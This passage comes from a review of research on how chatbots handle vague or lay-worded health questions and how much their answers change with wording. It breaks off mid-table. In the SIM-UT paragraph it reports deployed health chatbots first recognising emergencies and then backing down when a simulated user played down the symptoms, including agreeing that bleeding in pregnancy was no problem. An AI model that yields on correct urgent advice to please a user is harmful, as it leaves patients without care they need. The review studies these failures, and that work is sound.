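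The trial used common conditions, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for rare illnesses or unusual symptoms. All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. Studies of later models mostly test one part of the problem, whether a model will ask for what the patient has left out.

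### Whether newer models ask before they advise

A complete description of the patient does not guarantee good advice either. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and more care than necessary in 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home. OpenAI replied, according to Advisory Board (2026), that the study did not reflect typical use, because the chatbot is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and add context. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) raises a similar objection in its title. On this view, errors in a single-message test of triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, are partly due to the test's format.

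The objection is fair, but it makes the opening exchange more important. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, argue that most tests begin after someone has turned the patient's complaint into a clear medical problem. They use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague, played-down or misleadingly framed complaint and a problem a clinician could act on. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking a history agreed with the final one in 66 cases.

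To see what models do at this stage, the researchers wrote four cases that begin with short, often misspelled messages and reveal the danger later. One patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". The patient later mentions having diabetes and skipping insulin, so the cause could be diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication. The patient knows these facts and could state them in ordinary words, but has no particular reason to connect them with food poisoning.

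In July 2026, the researchers ran the four cases on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that approximate the companies' consumer assistants. Nine of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. Eight of the 12 asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, often in the same message as the advice. But no model asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.

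The models did better on the case that began "chest hurt". All three opened with emergency warning signs and asked questions. But all three answered "leg sore maybe pulled it" with advice for a strained muscle, although the patient turned out to have signs of a blood clot. The models seem to have accepted the patient's guess about the cause. The user chose to include that guess, so this kind of failure involves both the prompt and the model's response to it.

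Users may never answer questions that a chatbot asks after giving advice. In one of the four studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), people discussed their own health questions with a chatbot that placed clarifying questions at varying points in long replies. Only one of ten participants answered the clarifying questions directly. Others did not notice them or thought they were rhetorical.

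Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction telling the models to ask the most important questions first, correct unsafe plans, recommend a level of care and write a summary for a clinician. The number of first replies that gave self-care advice too early fell from nine to zero. A model that fails to ask questions can therefore ask them when told to, and a company could supply the instruction without involving the patient. Even with the instruction, though, only one of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication.

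These numbers are small, since each model ran each case once per condition. The researchers also wrote the cases, the instruction, and a scoring scheme that follows the instruction's four steps. They point out that early advice was not always unsafe.

A larger test suggests that a brief instruction often isn't enough to make a model ask for more information. For *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) rebuilt 500 cases from medical conversations and other patient questions so that patients disclose their symptoms in stages. At each stage, a model should ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. They tested 11 models on 269 held-out stages. Adding an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented improved the overall scores of ten models. But when the right action was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the replies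 with this instruction did so.

That figure may miss some questions, because GPT-5.5 had to decide which action each reply conveyed, and a reply counted under another action could still have included a question. The instruction to be action-oriented might also have discouraged asking. Scores from automated judges can be fragile too. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which used 50 conversations from a public health benchmark, reports that a model's apparent safety changed depending on who judged it. Its author also checked whether each prompt with information removed was impossible to answer, since cutting a sentence doesn't always remove anything the model needs.

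### When the missing facts arrive and don't help

Drawing out a fact is useful only if the model then uses it. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), Srirag, Zhao and colleagues had six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. The models rated the patient's urgency from 1 to 5 at five points in each conversation. The nurse asked all the questions, so the test measures only what the models do with the answers.

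The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement with the correct rating and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A rating that is far off lowers the score more than a near miss. Given the completed hospital record, the six models scored between 0.592 and 0.701. They scored considerably lower when given the conversations, and including more of a conversation did not significantly improve their scores.

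The researchers next deleted parts of the conversations. Removing the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, changed the scores at every later point, while removing turns from the middle made almost no difference. Yet the models could find relevant information in the later turns when asked for it. As the four open models processed more of each conversation, they assigned less and less probability to the correct rating.

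On 50 of the conversations, where the reader could choose when to commit to a rating, three clinicians each scored at least 0.887, while the best model scored 0.295. The clinicians usually waited longer before committing. Models generated most of the conversations in the study, but a separate set of 50 that clinicians wrote also showed no significant gain from the later turns.

This matters for the seven participants in Bean and colleagues' sample who added symptoms after an incomplete first message, because a fact supplied in the third message may not have the same effect as the same fact in the first, at least in triage. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) separately tested how well models question simulated emergency patients and how well they judge urgency, and found that models good at one were not consistently good at the other.

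Models may also change correct advice without any new information. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots that organisations had deployed in South Africa, Kenya and India. The chatbots ran on versions of ChatGPT, Claude or MedGemma, an open model adapted for medicine. They recognised emergencies at first, but backed down when the simulated user played down the symptoms. One agreed with a pregnant user that vaginal bleeding was not a problem because it had followed intercourse. The researchers had to script this resistance because simulated users are unrealistically cooperative by default. The lead authors work for a company that tests chatbots. Their examples show that the failure occurs, but not how often real patients would provoke it.

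### A newer model with people's own health questions

Sayres and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied real users with a newer model than those in the trial. In the largest of their four studies, 130 people in the US who were not health professionals each took a health question of their own to two chatbots, in random order. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash without special instructions. The other, Wayfinding AI, was a version of the same model that the researchers had trained to ask for context.

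Gemini 2.5 Flash asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies, while Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in 87.7%. When people wanted to know the cause of a symptom, their conversations averaged 4.96 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with Gemini. They often used the extra turns to answer Wayfinding AI's questions. They rated it as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which one to use in the future.

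The two chatbots also had different layouts. Wayfinding AI showed its current answer in a separate column, which made its questions harder to miss. The study therefore can't separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of the layout. Both probably matter, since so few people answered the questions in the earlier version.

The study measured participants' satisfaction but not whether they came away with the right idea of what was wrong. The UK trial gives a reason not to treat satisfaction as a sign of correct understanding. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming a relevant condition.

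Records from a public symptom checker cover far more users but present a similar difficulty. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 assessments that people completed on the Symptomate website between January and August 2025, using either a structured questionnaire or a conversation with a language model. The comparison is interesting because a questionnaire spares users from deciding what to mention. But the records can't show which format led more people to the right care, because users chose the format themselves and the records contain the tool's recommendation and what users said they would do next, but no independent diagnosis.

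## How much answers change when only the wording changes

The two people in the medical trial who got opposite advice about a headache had given GPT-4o slightly different facts as well as different words. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers measure prompt sensitivity by giving a model several prompts with the same meaning and comparing the results.

It can be hard to tell whether two prompts mean the same thing. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) defines paraphrases as units of language that carry the same meaning but can use different words and structures, and notes that some pairs are paraphrases only in certain contexts. "My dog is sick" and "My chihuahua is sick" mean nearly the same thing to a neighbour who knows the dog, but a vet would learn the breed only from the second.

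### The spread and the flip rate

The simplest measure of prompt sensitivity is the spread, which is the best accuracy minus the worst. If a model answers the same test questions under $k$ wordings, with accuracies $A_1, \dots, A_k$, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_j A_j - \min_j A_j$$

Some researchers report the standard deviation of the accuracies instead, which depends less on one unusually bad wording.

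The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes from one wording to another. It can be high even when the spread is zero. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under wordings A and B, with these results:

| | Right under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong under A | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model scores 80 with both wordings, yet 40 questions switch between right and wrong. That is the maximum, because each question that switches must be wrong under one wording, and each wording has only 20 wrong answers. If the model had missed the same 20 questions both times, none would have switched, and both scores would still be 80.

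With more than two wordings, there are several ways to count flips. One is to ask how often two wordings picked at random would get different answers. If a share $p_l$ of the wordings gets answer $l$ to a question, that chance is

$$1 - \sum_l p_l^2$$

which is one minus the repeat rate that the Bell researchers used in 1983 for people choosing words. Another is to count a question as changed if any wording gets a different answer, and this figure tends to grow as researchers try more wordings. A question with one odd answer in 12 counts as changed on the second method. On the first, two random wordings disagree about it only 15% of the time.

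Someone choosing between models can reasonably look at the spread, but the flip rate matters more to a user who asks one question once, because that user never sees an average.

### Separating wording from chance

Chance also affects the answers, because chat products usually pick each word partly at random. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time under either of two wordings. If each wording is run once, one answer will be right and the other wrong 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the wording makes no difference. An experimenter can separate the effect of wording from chance by running each wording several times and checking whether answers differ more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

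In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much current models' answers can vary at random. They gave nine models 285 prompts about minor accidents, four times each with identical wording. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in shallow water when an e-book reader falls in beside it, and the model has to say which to deal with first. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol switched between the two choices on about 8% of the prompts, while DeepSeek V4 Pro switched on about 35%.

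Many researchers limit random variation in a model's answers by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, to zero or close to it. The model then nearly always picks the most probable word, so most of the remaining differences between answers come from the prompt.

Testing at temperature zero can make a tiny effect look large. Suppose one wording of a yes-or-no question gives "yes" a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%. At temperature zero, the model answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. In a product with ordinary randomness, the two wordings would produce nearly the same mix of answers, and a user who got a bad reply would gain about as much from resending the same prompt as from rewording it.

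### Results from 2021 to 2024

Some of the first experiments on this question tested whether models used the meaning of an instruction at all. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, gave models two sentences and had them judge whether the second followed from the first. They hand-wrote more than 30 templates for this task. Some were proper instructions, such as "Can we infer that" followed by the second sentence. Some were misleading, such as a question about whether the text was sports news. Others had a remark about boiling bonito flakes in place of the instruction.

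The models had between 235 million and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and most of the tests gave them some worked examples. With one exception, the models did about as well with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. With 16 examples, GPT-3, the largest, also did about as well with misleading instructions, and did clearly worse only when the prompt contained only the two sentences. The exception was T0++, which its developers had trained on many tasks written as instructions. Without examples, its accuracy was different for each kind of template, though Webson and Pavlick thought it still did too well with the bad ones.

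The worked examples may explain much of this, since a model can infer the task from them and ignore the instruction. The result also shows that a low flip rate is not necessarily good, because a model that ignores its instructions gives stable answers however a user words them. A rewording test checks whether a model keeps its answer when the meaning stays the same, but a useful model should also change its answer when the meaning changes.

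In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the wording of prompts the same and changed only the formatting. With LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. How well a format worked with one model only weakly predicted how well it worked with another, so users couldn't learn one good layout and use it everywhere.

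The 76 points are a maximum, not a typical result. They come from prompts that contain worked examples in a fixed layout, and ordinary users rarely write such prompts.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions themselves, on a much larger scale. They collected results on 6.5 million instances from 20 models and 39 tasks. Different wordings of an instruction led to very different accuracies and changed which models performed best. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers building a product compare models using the best prompt for each, and that developers interested in robustness average scores over a large collection of prompts. The average is closer to what non-expert users will get, because they have no test set for finding the best prompt.

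### Whether the scoring was at fault

Measured accuracy depends on how the experimenter marks the answers, and many of these tests used mechanical rules. One common rule for multiple-choice tests treats the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what the model writes. Other rules look for a fixed pattern in the reply, or count the words it shares with the correct answer. Under one word-counting rule, "Fifty years" gets half marks when the answer key has "50 years".

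Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that these rules caused much of the apparent sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), using 12 prompt templates for each. They marked the answers with the usual rules, then again with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

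The difference was large for Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under the mechanical rule, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The mechanical rule also made the ranking of four open models unstable. The average correlation between rankings from different templates was 0.30 under the rule and 0.92 under the judge, where 1 means the same order every time.

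The templates suggest how this could happen. One required a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]" and another required "The answer is [choice]". A model about to write either sentence may give very little probability to a bare letter, so the rule may be comparing options that the model was not going to write.

Two further results support their case. On a mathematics benchmark whose rules recognise equivalent expressions, scores were about as stable under mechanical marking as under the judge. Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model of the same generation as the one with the 76-point difference, and the standard deviation of its scores fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge marked the answers. The older measurements may therefore have been exaggerated, in which case newer models are less of an improvement than they seem. But Hua and colleagues did not rerun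 Sclar and colleagues' experiment, so it is unclear how much of the 76-point difference would remain if the judge marked those answers.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found a similar fault by rewording the answers instead of the prompts. In their example, a model trained on more Brazilian than European Portuguese would give "ônibus" a higher probability than "autocarro", though both mean "bus". The mechanical rule would count this preference as knowledge or ignorance, depending on which word the test used. When they replaced only the correct answers in a science test with the rewordings to which their models assigned the highest probability, accuracy rose by about 8 points for the smallest model and 14 points for two larger ones. When they reworded only the wrong answers, accuracy fell by about 12 or 13 points.

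They also trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so that both could learn the same facts. The English model scored 5.3 points higher under the mechanical rule, but when the models had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

These results are a good reason not to treat large spreads as evidence that models misunderstand ordinary words. But individual answers can still change with the wording, as Hua and colleagues' own study shows. To check the judge, they had three students mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%.

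Hua and colleagues report both measures for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, but the correctness of its answers changed on 14% of the sampled questions. Hua and colleagues take the remaining 86% as a sign that wording has little effect. That reading is reasonable to a degree, because with 12 templates, a single odd reply is enough to count against a question. If Gemma-2 had its usual accuracy of about 90% on the sample, their agreement statistic implies that two templates picked at random would give different results on only about 4% of the questions. Some of the disagreement on GPQA-Diamond probably came from guessing, since a small model can't know many of the answers.

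The templates also kept the question fixed and varied only the text around it. That suits a study of benchmarks, but a chatbot user has to word the question too.

### Rewording the question itself

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase questions from two factual sets and two mathematics sets, each in several ways. They discarded any paraphrase that was too close to the original or failed an automatic check of its meaning, then ran 13 models on the rest without random sampling.

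Their mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the answer to the original wording gets a different mark from the majority of answers across all wordings. These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models they tested:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, average over wordings | Accuracy, majority over wordings | Mismatch rate | Questions with any change of mark |
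|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, about one question in seven was marked differently for the majority answer than for the original, but the gains and losses cancelled out, so the two scores were within 0.1 points of each other. Across all the models and benchmarks, accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, while the mismatch rate reached 23%.

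Some of these changes involve replies in which the model declines to answer. The factual tests mark such replies "not attempted" rather than right or wrong, and a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a mismatch. How often a model attempts an answer seems to depend quite a lot on the prompt. Faghih and colleagues also asked models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. This raised GPT-3.5's correct answers from 9.2% to 12.3% of the questions, but it also raised its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined far fewer questions.

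The lower averages on GSM8K also need careful interpretation. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points when Faghih and colleagues averaged over the rewordings. It would be odd for strong and weak models to be so similarly sensitive to wording, so the drop may have other causes. The models may have seen the original problems in training, and some of the rewordings may have been faulty. People who checked a sample of the GSM8K pairs agreed with the automatic check on only 92.4% of them, so a few rewordings may have changed the correct answer.

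Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter check, using only rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted as having the same meaning. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. They say that the stricter check leaves their conclusions unchanged, and in general it does. But for the stronger models on simple mathematics, perhaps a third to a half of the apparent sensitivity came from rewordings that may not have preserved the meaning.

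Increasing model size improves consistency more on mathematics than on factual questions. Among the Qwen 3 models, the mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 17.7% in the smallest to 4.1% in the largest. On SimpleQA, the rate was 21.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 15.0% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. Letting the models reason at length before answering also reduced mismatches but did not eliminate them.

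GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 both date from 2025, and the strongest models of 2026 may do better. Results on somewhat newer models are mixed. *Brittlebench*, which Janeiro and colleagues cite, found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning lowered frontier models' accuracy by up to 12% and changed the models' ranking in most comparisons. The 12% is again a worst case, but it suggests that overall scores aren't always steady either.

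*PSF-Med* (2026) reworded questions about medical images and measured how often each model's answer changed. On the same benchmark, that rate varied by a factor of 11 across models. GPT-5-mini changed its answer for 19.3% of rewordings and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 22.8%. These two figures come from 500 questions that the researchers selected because many models had changed their answers to them, so they are weak evidence of how often rewording would affect an ordinary question.

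*PSF-Med* also compared kinds of rewording. Replacing one word with another caused the fewest flips in every model. Changes near a negation, such as asking about the absence of a finding instead of its presence, caused the most. At least for this task, a user's choice between synonyms seems to matter less than how they frame the question.

### Tasks without a single right answer

Many requests have no answer key. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) examines models that grade other models' replies, a task where the instruction has to convey a standard such as "interesting" or "helpful". The researchers had Claude 3 Opus reword each task's original grading prompt four ways, then ran all five versions on five models with the temperature close to zero.

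They also included the controls that many studies lack. They ran the same prompt five times, both near temperature zero and at 0.7, and had ten people grade replies using the same reworded instructions. The results are in Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Who graded, and what varied | Fleiss' kappa |
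|---|---|
| Models, same wording repeated, temperature near zero | 0.89 |
| Models, same wording repeated, temperature 0.7 | 0.39 |
| Models, five wordings, temperature near zero (average) | 0.40 |
| People, reworded instructions | 0.80 |

Rewording clearly had an effect beyond chance when the temperature was near zero. (The average of 0.40 comes from the results by model and task. Subasic and colleagues give an even lower figure, 0.24, elsewhere.) But at a temperature of 0.7, repeating one prompt produced as much disagreement as rewording it did near zero. A person using a chatbot with that much randomness could easily attribute a change in the answer to their wording when it would have happened anyway.

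The rewordings in this study were looser than those of Faghih and colleagues. For example, one prompt's test of whether a reply is "understandable" was reworded as whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal letter could pass the first test and fail the second. The people who checked the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average, so some of the models' disagreement may be a correct response to a difference in meaning. That difference can't explain all of the disagreement, because the human graders used the same instructions and agreed much more closely.

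Some models' grades barely changed with the wording. When Kimi-K2.5 graded whether answers were faithful to a source text, its kappa was 0.90 across the five wordings, about the same as when it repeated one wording. GPT-oss-120B reached 0.85 when it compared answers with a correct one. The judge in Hua and colleagues' study did a similar job, so it is less likely that it was too sensitive to wording to trust. Agreement was lower for looser standards, at 0.39 for "interesting" and 0.26 for the overall quality of a conversation.

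Subasic and colleagues found no type of wording that reliably worked better. Prompts that were closer in meaning, according to an automatic measure, did not produce more similar grades. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to teach users a few safe phrasings. They also compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1 and concluded that the problem persists across generations. But they report how far the two models agreed, which doesn't show how much GPT-5.1's grades change with the wording.

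In creative work, rewording a prompt can change how models rank against each other as well as their individual replies. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how far models depart from familiar forms, used five handwritten rewordings of its creative prompt and collected ten responses per model for each. The correlation between the models' rankings under two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because each model gave only ten responses per wording.

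Experiments that deliberately change the meaning provide the clearest evidence that models can also disregard changes in wording. *Framing Matters* (2026) presented decisions to six families of models and used plain paraphrases as a baseline for noise. Telling the story in value-laden terms raised the flip rate 21.3 percentage points above that baseline, and changing the period the story covered raised it by 8.6 points. Making the story more vivid had no more effect than a paraphrase.

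Li and colleagues found a similar contrast in the models' written reasoning. Models that dealt with the Labrador first often cited a rule such as "living beings come before property". When the researchers neutralised such statements in three Qwen models, the models favoured the person or animal less often, by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Paraphrasing the rule without changing its meaning did not have this effect.

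The idea that overall rates now hold steady while individual answers change is therefore about right for questions with a definite answer, provided the marking recognises a correct reply in any form. It fits grading and creative tasks less well, because their totals and rankings can change too. In both cases, a model shows brittle grounding, as defined earlier, if its answer changes between two everyday wordings that give the same information and chance has been ruled out. Such changes are real, but mechanical marking, random variation and careless paraphrases have all made them look more common than they are.

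### Who writes the rewordings

None of the wordings in these studies came from people who were struggling to say what they wanted. GPT-4o wrote the templates for Hua and colleagues, including one with the instruction to "channel your inner detective", which few people would type before a question about a historical date. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the questions for Faghih and colleagues, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the grading prompts for Subasic and colleagues. Webson and Pavlick wrote theirs by hand, and *AlienBench* also uses wordings that its researchers wrote by hand.

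Faghih and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for some paraphrases in a casual tone, but they gave it the complete question and told it to preserve every detail, so it produced fluent, complete questions in relaxed English. A person who doesn't know the technical term may instead describe the thing in a roundabout way, use a related term with a different meaning, or leave the detail out.

Faghih and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because real users' wording varies more than the paraphrases in their study. That is plausible, and the flip rate among real users may also be higher for another reason. Benchmark questions usually contain everything the model needs, whereas real prompts often leave requirements unstated, which Yang and colleagues found makes results less stable. In that case, missing information would be part of the cause, and a higher flip rate would not show how much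 the wording contributed.

In Faghih and colleagues' tests, rewording made some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, so the total number of correct answers changed little. A high flip rate therefore doesn't show that ordinary wording gets worse answers. To find out whether non-experts are at a disadvantage, a researcher would have to write each request in both lay and expert language, keep the facts the same, and compare the average quality of the answers.

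## Technical terms compared with everyday language

It is hard to keep the facts the same in lay and expert wording, because a technical term often implies additional facts. A term may also change the model's answer for reasons unrelated to those facts.

### How a technical term could help

A single term can convey several requirements. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about "embezzlement" tells it that the money was taken unlawfully and that the person who took it held a position of trust. Someone who asks "What happens if you take money from work?" specifies neither, and could be asking about borrowing from petty cash with permission. If the term helps because it conveys these details, then "secretly keeping money my employer trusted me with" should help about as much.

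A technical term may also resemble the expert text the model learned from. "What causes pins and needles in both hands?" and "What causes bilateral paraesthesia of the hands?" mean the same thing, but medical textbooks favour the second wording. The technical question might therefore lead the model to draw more on clinical writing and less on internet forums. The advantage is probably small for common symptoms. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) mentions that clinicians have seen ChatGPT translate "pins and needles" into "paraesthesia" by itself and then suggest causes.

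Finally, a technical term can suggest that the user is an expert. A nurse might ask for the "contraindications to ibuprofen", while a patient asks who shouldn't take it. The model may give the nurse a longer, more technical list with fewer reminders to see a doctor. That suits the nurse, but a patient who copied "contraindications" from a leaflet could get the same kind of answer and find it harder to use.

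Experiments could distinguish between three ways a technical term might improve a model's answer. If the term helps by adding facts, stating the same facts in plain words should remove its advantage. If it helps by resembling expert text, the advantage should remain after the same rewording. If it helps by signalling expertise, a plain medical question should get a better answer when the user mentions being a doctor.

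### A translation that changed the diagnosis

In *Am I eligible?*, Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi (2025) tested whether models could match people to clinical trials using profiles written in the language patients use. They started with 50 medical profiles, each describing a patient's latest visit to a doctor or hospital. When asked to rewrite the profiles, GPT-4o and Llama 3 sometimes dropped important facts, such as the patient's gender. So Aguiar, who has no medical degree, rewrote all 50 by hand after studying how six people with varied backgrounds described their own health.

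The researchers paired the profiles with trials' entry criteria, which produced 7,007 pairs. They tested four open models on 1,578 of these, and each model had to decide whether the patient was eligible. The scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to eligible and ineligible patients. Random guessing scored 50.

| Model | Patient language | Medical language | Difference | Difference when the prompt cast the model as a medical practitioner |
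|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 66.0 | 72.1 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1 | 65.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.8 | 73.1 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 60.7 | 70.8 | 10.1 | 14.7 |

Medical language did better in all eight comparisons, but by very different amounts. The smallest differences may be due to chance, since every comparison used the same 50 profiles and the models' wording was partly random.

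One profile shows how the translation could cause an error. The medical version described a patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the disease the trial was recruiting for. The patient version used only the word "sclerosis", which could also mean multiple sclerosis, a different disease. The researchers had Qwen2.5-14B explain its decision, and the explanation included the correct point that sclerosis is not necessarily ALS. A careful human reader would have had the same doubt, because the translation had removed the name of the disease. A real patient with ALS would very probably know that name.

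Other translations were more accurate. "Zyloric" is a brand name for allopurinol, so it identifies the same drug. "Fluid in my ear" is a less exact match for "ear discharge", because it could also mean fluid trapped behind the eardrum.

Aguiar and colleagues conclude that the difference in scores comes mainly from patients' less precise terms. This is plausible, but they looked closely at only two profiles, and the second is evidence against it. It described a woman with osteoarthritis, and the patient version greatly simplified her physical examination findings. Qwen2.5-14B judged that version correctly, but with the medical version it took one symptom as a sign of another disease that would have excluded her.

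The patient profiles were also longer, averaging 116 words compared with 98, and contained expressions of fear or worry. Any of these changes could have affected the scores.

To separate wording from information, an experimenter would need four versions of the ALS profile:

| | Leaves the disease open | Identifies the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday wording | "a disease of the nerves" | "Lou Gehrig's disease" |
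| Technical wording | "a neurodegenerative disorder" | "amyotrophic lateral sclerosis" |

Comparing two versions in the same column tests the effect of the wording, and comparing two in the same row tests the effect of the information. Changing "ALS" to "sclerosis" removes information without making the wording much plainer.

### More specific words, and more words

Replacing general words with specific ones doesn't reliably help when the question is already complete. Schreiter (2025), in *Prompt Engineering*, used a program to replace nouns, verbs or adjectives in questions from science, medicine, law and school mathematics with words of low, intermediate or high specificity. The program took the replacements from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and replaced a third, two thirds or all of the eligible words of one type. Of 2,290 sampled questions,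 1,731 had enough replaceable nouns and 1,298 had enough replaceable verbs.

The four models were Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Large 2 and two smaller ones. Making the vocabulary more specific had no significant effect overall, but very specific verbs made the models significantly worse at reasoning tasks. Schreiter also reports that each model did best within a certain range of specificity. Some range will score highest in any set of results, so this finding needs checking on new questions.

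The thesis's method was unlikely to improve answers, because an exam question already contains what the model needs and a narrower word can add only a fact that the examiner didn't intend. In one example, replacing "dog" with "poodle" turns a question about dogs in general into one about a single breed. The program also had to identify which sense of a word the question used, to avoid replacing a biological cell with a prison cell. The model used for this step was right 79% of the time in a check on 50 words. The null result is therefore good evidence that specific vocabulary doesn't generally improve answers, but it provides little evidence about whether the right term would help a user who lacks it.

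Mama and colleagues varied how clearly patients expressed themselves. A language model wrote 3,600 sets of three patient narratives, with all three narratives in a set based on the same symptoms. The clean version was brief, the medium-noise version rambled a little, and the heavy-noise version was 150 to 390 words long. The researchers trained three models to name the diagnosis from clean narratives, then tested them on all three versions.

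| Accuracy | BERT | ClinicalBERT | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean narratives | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Medium noise | 86.7% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
| Heavy noise | 79.2% | 86.2% | 87.1% |

Noise lowered every model's accuracy, but the drop is poor evidence about the effect of lay vocabulary. In the published example, the clean version already uses everyday words to describe a patient with sensitive skin and dents in the nails, whose correct diagnosis is psoriasis. The heavy-noise version adds terrible itching, hives, a high pollen count and a new cat. These new facts point towards an allergy and might well have misled a doctor too.

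All three models are also much smaller and older in design than the ones behind current chatbots. They were trained only on clean narratives, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar style. ClinicalBERT did better with heavy noise than with medium noise, which suggests that the amount of noise was not the only factor affecting performance.

In language teaching, an expert's prompt produced a much larger improvement, although the expert had again supplied facts. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a study of whether models can replace language teachers, included a count of how many of 18 food-science terms, such as "lycopene" and "carotenoid", a model detected. GPT-4o detected four with a generic prompt and 17 with a prompt written by an instructor who knew the discipline, the topic and the style of writing expected of students.

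The instructor's prompt named the field, and a student could do the same without technical vocabulary by writing "this is for a food science class". But the student may not know that the model needs this information. Course materials could also supply the context. GPT-5 detected all 18 terms when the instructor's prompt also included passages from textbooks and lectures.

### The same evidence for both kinds of question

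*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) limited the effect of lost information by putting the relevant research into the prompt. Each question asked whether a treatment worked or how effective it was, and came with summaries of the clinical trials that could answer it. The questions concerned 363 reviews of medical evidence. A model rewrote the names of treatments and conditions at about the reading level of a ten-year-old, and a team that included a physician checked the rewrites.

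The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked some questions twice in identical words, and others once positively ("Does X work for Y?") and once negatively ("Does X not work for Y?"). Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the two answers drew the same conclusion from the evidence.

| Share of pairs with the same conclusion | Plain language | Technical language |
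|---|---|---|
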